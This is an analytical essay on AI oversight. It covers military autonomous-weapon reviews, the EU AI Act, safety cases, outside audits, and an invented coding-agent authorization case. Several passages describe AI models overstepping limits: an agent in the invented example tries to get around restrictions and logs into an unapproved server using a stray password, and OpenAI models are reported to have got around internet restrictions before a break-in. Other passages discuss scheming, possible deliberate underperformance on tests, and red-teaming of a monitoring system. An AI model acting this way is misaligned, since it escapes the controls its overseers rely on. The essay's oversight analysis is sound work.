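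Outsiders cannot tell how well the process works. In 2023, Breaking Defense reported a Pentagon statement that implied no weapon had yet needed senior review, although later statements were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would not discuss the reviews.

### The directive in 2026

On June 5, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and review it every year. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary that weaker safeguards would increase the risk of friendly fire and civilian harm. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described both senior reviews as current, and the department does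 not appear to have published a replacement directive since.

Congress may also intervene. Coons and Reed's (2026) *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would write review requirements into law, so a defense secretary could not change them alone. A House committee wants the directive to cover mission planning too, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the prospects for final passage uncertain.

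Wood and Hamilton argue that cutting paperwork will not solve the main problem, which is that a company can retrain a model on fresh battlefield data faster than the government can test the last version. If review starts only when a weapon is ready to deploy, any defect it finds may also affect every later version built on the same work. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms to review systems during development. Developers would get advice early and at little expense, but companies could decide when to take it, and the advisers would lose some of their independence. The arrangement would work better as preparation for the senior reviews than as a reason to shorten them.

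A new military command could bring the two decisions closer together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 2027 and is seeking acquisition powers for it from Congress. Most commands use weapons that the armed services have bought for them. A command that bought its own weapons would probably understand them better, but it would also have an interest in defending its purchases.

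The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who sets the operating limits. Anthropic refused to allow its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons because it considered frontier models too unreliable. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier model in such weapons. Trump's June memorandum told agencies to ensure that no company could, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on. An army has good reason to want this protection, since a supplier could otherwise switch off its equipment in a war. But the requirement leaves the developer with no technical means of enforcing a limit it thinks necessary, so the limit would hold only if the military understood and respected it.

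### The EU AI Act: the provider and the deployer

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives the two decisions to two kinds of organization. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses it professionally. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and an employer using the program is a deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses in areas such as hiring, credit, welfare and policing.

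Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those for risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider does the assessment itself and signs a declaration that the system complies. For biometric systems, an outside organization called a notified body must do the assessment unless the provider has fully applied the EU's recognized technical standards. AI in regulated products follows the product's existing procedure, which for many medical devices involves a notified body. The employer in the example would therefore be relying on a design approval that the seller gave its own product.

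The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.

Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a system. This applies to public bodies such as welfare offices, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer would not need to do an assessment. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to a regulator but doesn't have to wait for approval, so it authorizes its own use.

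The provider has most of the information the deployer needs and passes it on in the instructions for use, which must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known limitations and foreseeable risks. The detailed technical file is for regulators, so a deployer has little to check the instructions against except its own experience. The provider must also monitor the system after sale, and it depends on deployers to report what happens.

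A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. Changes that the provider specified in advance do not count, even in a system that continues to learn. The US takes a similar approach to AI in medical devices.

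Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A company that starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants also becomes the provider, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The company must then assess a system it did not build. The original developer must supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception is fair to a developer whose customer ignores its terms, but it can leave the new provider without the information it needs for a proper assessment.

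The duties for high-risk systems in the Act's listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to postpone the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly. There is therefore almost no evidence yet of how the division between provider and deployer works in practice.

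### A judge's permission for each use

Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned law enforcement from using "real-time remote biometric identification", such as live facial recognition, in public places, with a few exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes, but only if their member state has first passed its own law allowing that use.

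Even then, the police need authorization for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. It must find, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and limited to the time, place and people strictly required. In an urgent case, the police can start without authorization and apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

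This is the widest separation in any of these regimes, because the provider, the police and the judge work for different institutions. But the judge may know the least about the technology. If a system wrongly flags one passer-by in 10,000, it would produce about ten false matches a day in a station with 100,000 daily passengers, perhaps in a search for a single suspect. The provider knows the error rate from its tests, and the police know the size of the crowd and where they will put the cameras. A judge needs all of this information to decide whether the search is proportionate, and will usually get it from the police, who want the search approved.

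## What has to pass between the two decisions for an AI system

An authorizing body that did not design the system, such as a judge ruling on live facial recognition or an employer installing hiring software, can weigh only the facts that others provide. The handover record is the document that passes the approving body's limits, open risks and disagreements to the people who decide on use. The EU's instructions for use contain part of this record, and NASA's flight paperwork contains most of it. For an AI system, the record needs seven items.

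| Item | What the approving body writes down | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Exact configuration | The versions of the weights, instructions, safeguards and tools, and the access rights | People use a version that nobody approved, as Anthropic's contractors did without the bioweapons classifiers |
| Operating limits | Permitted users, tasks and connections, with the reason for each limit | People use a sound component in conditions nobody tested, as on Ariane 5 |
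| Test evidence | The results, and what the tests missed or did badly | A summary leaves out the bad news, as shuttle briefings left out the cold |
| Waivers and residual risks | Each unmet requirement and known risk, and who accepted it | Nobody knows who owns a risk, as when Starliner was in orbit |
| Dissent | The objection in the dissenter's own words, and the reply | Senior officials never hear the objection, as before Challenger's launch |
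| End conditions | A date and a list of events that end the authorization | Permission outlasts its evidence, as with the shuttle's foam |
| Who can stop operation | Names, deputies and the technical means | A body has authority on paper only, like the board Microsoft bypassed |

A product name does not identify a configuration, but engineers can identify files by a hash value, a short string computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* that makers of proprietary operating systems now provide such values for each component, while outsiders cannot confirm that an AI model in use is the one the auditors tested. A hash can identify a model's weights, but it can't show whether a machine has an open internet connection, so someone still has to check that on the machine.

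The authorizing body needs to know the reason for a limit to judge what it would take to lift it. A limit such as "no internet access" may have been imposed because the system misbehaved when testers gave it a connection, in which case it needs a repair, or because nobody tried connecting it, in which case it needs a test.

Test results should come with an account of their weaknesses because a correct conclusion can rest on poor evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An official who received only the conclusion would have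 been right about Opus 4.6 but would not have known what to check before applying the same conclusion to the next model.

An approval can also state in advance how far it extends. According to METR (2025), Anthropic argued in its pilot report on sabotage risk that the report's conclusion would hold for future models within a specified scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds.

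Someone must have the power to stop a system before anyone can record who holds that power. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. The UK AI Security Institute can test models when companies cooperate, but there is no guarantee that anyone will act if the institute disagrees with a developer about a model's safety.

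### Safety cases as a candidate record

Part of this record could be a safety case, a structured argument written for a stated use in a stated setting. Google DeepMind's framework relies on this kind of argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. A safety case's writers start with a broad claim, break it into smaller ones, and explain why the evidence supports each. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a step in the argument.

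In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument had two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

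If both steps are right, the model cannot cause severe harm in this way, whatever its goals are.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised the safety case as unusually explicit, but it lacked several things an authorizing body would need. It did not specify whether the approved system included tools, long-term memory and guardrails. It covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether that meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not define severe harm, describe what would make the argument invalid, or explain why the doubts DeepMind itself had listed were acceptable.

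The reviewers challenged the first step with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The outage came from a careless update, not a scheming model, but it shows that a very harmful change can pass ordinary checks without being skillfully hidden. On the second step, they judged the tests moderate evidence about the tasks DeepMind had designed and only weak evidence about real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model underperformed on purpose.

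Barrett and colleagues assessed the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision. Some of the gaps would be normal in a research paper but serious in a handover record.

Other critics object to the way AI companies use the method. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers who write their own case may reason toward the answer they want. A team trying to show that a model can't carry out cyberattacks might choose test tasks less likely to bring out that ability, without meaning to deceive anyone.

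Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases begin too late. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests before release are only one part of the argument for its safety. AI developers tend to finish a model and then argue that it is safe because they have found nothing wrong with it. Such a case can become "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision.

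Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, doubts that there is much to verify yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove, so outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

That criticism applies most clearly to broad claims, such as that a model cannot scheme. It is much easier to check that a particular agent on a particular machine cannot reach the internet, so developers could start by writing short safety cases for individual operating limits. A safety case would need additions to serve as the whole handover record, because it is an argument about the system and need not include anyone's dissent or name the person who can switch the system off.

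### What outside auditors would need to see

Auditors who see only the handover record can check that it is consistent but not that it is true. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving auditors the same access as employees who assess similar risks, including access to live systems, staff and internal documents. A developer that refuses a request for information should have to give a specific reason.

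Two early trials show what access can achieve and how its terms can limit it. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

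With better access, auditors could choose a few deployments at random and compare what is running with what the record describes. They could read the raw logs, interview people who dissented and try the stop control. Even then, they could not promise that a company had hidden nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception only at the highest. The paper describes the top two levels as not yet technically achievable.

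Auditors and companies also have to agree on what the public may see. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators such as METR see that information and report their conclusions. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes the company as saying that it cannot veto METR's publications and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance.

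Anthropic had broader rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could redact anything not public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and publish its conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

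Readers outside the company have to take much of that judgment on trust. An authorizing body needs the full record, under secrecy rules if necessary, because it will be accountable for the decision. The public gets a redacted version.

Illinois's governor signed a law on July 6 that will require the largest AI developers to undergo a yearly outside audit, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). Configurations change too often for a yearly audit to cover each one, but auditors could check whether a company keeps accurate handover records and acts on them.

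### An invented example: a coding agent and its customers' systems

The company, the agent and all the numbers in this example are invented.

A software company has an AI agent that writes and repairs the company's own code. In March, its design office approved the agent for use on sealed machines without internet access, with an engineer checking every change. The handover record describes 400 test jobs. In six of them, the agent tried to get around a restriction, for instance by using a password it had found in a file. These attempts failed because the machines were sealed. The head of engineering accepted the remaining risk by name.

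In May, the support department asks to connect the agent to the systems of 200 customers so that it can find faults and install repairs overnight. An official in a separate operations office, who has to authorize the request, compares it with the record. The agent would have a network connection, nobody would check its changes, and its mistakes would affect other companies. The six workarounds now matter much more. They occurred in 1.5 percent of the test jobs, so if the agent did 200 jobs a night, the company could expect about three attempts each night on customers' live systems.

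The official refuses the request and offers the support department two options:

- It can ask the design office to approve the agent for connected use. The office would build copies of customers' systems and test the agent on them, which would take about eight weeks.
- It can restrict the new use until it fits the approved limits. Customers would send in their log files, the agent would study them on a sealed machine, and an engineer would check and install any repair. This would need a new authorization, because the agent would be handling customers' data, but the trial could start within days.

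The support department starts using log files but finds the work slow. As a compromise, it proposes connecting the agent to one server at each of five customers who have volunteered, through a read-only account that would let it look at files but not change them. The design office has to decide on this proposal, even though it sounds like an operating restriction, because the approval excludes any connection.

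The office agrees to a shorter test because the request is smaller. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access before they broke into Hugging Face, so the office tests the barrier itself. In ten days, the agent completes 150 jobs on copied systems and never leaves the permitted server. The true escape rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. The office records this weakness and amends the limits to allow the five connections.

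A security engineer objects because customers often leave passwords in their files, the copied systems contained none, and the agent has used a stray password before. With a password, the agent would no longer be confined to a read-only account. The official adds a filter that hides passwords but lets the trial go ahead, and records the engineer's objection and the reply.

The authorization lasts 30 days and covers five customers, during working hours only, with an engineer watching. It ends early if the agent reaches any other server. The engineer on duty and each customer can cut the connection.

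On day 12, the filter misses a password in an unusual format. The agent uses it to log in to a second server, apparently to look for the cause of a fault. It changes nothing there, but the login is an anomaly because the approved analysis had ruled it out. The engineer cuts the connection, and the authorization ends. The matter returns to design approval, although the official could have asked for a better filter and resumed the trial, because the design office had approved the connections on the assumption that a read-only account would confine the agent, and the login disproved it. The office bases its next test on the dissent and plants passwords in the copied systems.

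### The same request under four arrangements

In this version, two offices in one company shared the work. The operations office brought in someone who had not chosen the tests, and the limited trial could begin about two weeks after the support department proposed it. But both offices reported to the same chief executive, who could overrule either to please an important customer. Each office might also assume that the other had tested the password filter, so the record has to assign that check to a named person.

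If one body made both decisions, it could start the trial as soon as the ten-day test ended. Its members would remember the six workarounds without having to read about them, and it would be clear who was responsible. However, the manager who heard the security engineer's objection would also have chosen the tests it criticized. After day 12, the same manager could improve the filter and declare the problem solved, and nobody else would be entitled to ask whether the design approval still held.

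In a third arrangement, the company would approve the design and a regulator would authorize connections to other firms' systems. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not require such authorization, but it divides knowledge between companies and government in a similar way. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the law relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

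A regulator would not lose a customer by refusing, and it might have seen another company's agent misuse a password. But it would learn of the six workarounds and the engineer's objection only if the company reported them. It could not rule on every department's request within days, so it would probably license a class of connections after a few months and leave individual cases to the company. If something then went wrong, the company and the regulator could each blame the other, because the regulator would have licensed the class without seeing this connection.

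In the fourth arrangement, an independent assessor examines the agent and a separate official decides. The assessor would design its own tests and, having experience with other agents, might well plant passwords from the start. The first assessment might take five weeks, and later ones might take less time if the assessor already worked inside the company.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an assessor can be too weak to matter. Gyges considers METR understaffed and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A company may also leave an available check unused. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), Anthropic's trustees had not used their power to request an outside review of the August Risk Report.

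Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee formally accountable for responding to an assessor's findings. Serious disputes would go to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to a government agency. In the example, the assessor would then answer for the accuracy of the findings and the official for accepting the risk. The official might still treat a favorable report as permission and stop thinking about the risk.

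| | One body | Two offices in one company | Company and regulator | Assessor and separate decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the limited trial | 10 days | 2 weeks | A few months | 5 weeks |
| Knowledge | The most, including what nobody wrote down | Good if the record is complete | Limited to what the company discloses, plus experience of other companies | Good if the assessor has staff-level access |
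| Independence | None | From the design team, but not from the company | From the company, but not from political pressure | Depends on who pays the assessor and who can dismiss it |
| Clarity of ownership | Clear | Clear if the record assigns every check | Easily blurred | Clear if the decider cannot blame the assessor |

Under all four arrangements, the engineer on duty should be able to cut the connection on day 12 without asking anyone. The arrangements differ when the company wants to restore it. A single body could do so that evening, perhaps too soon, while a regulator might need months to review the new evidence. Meanwhile, the company could keep repairing faults from log files on its sealed machines, because that authorization never depended on the connection.
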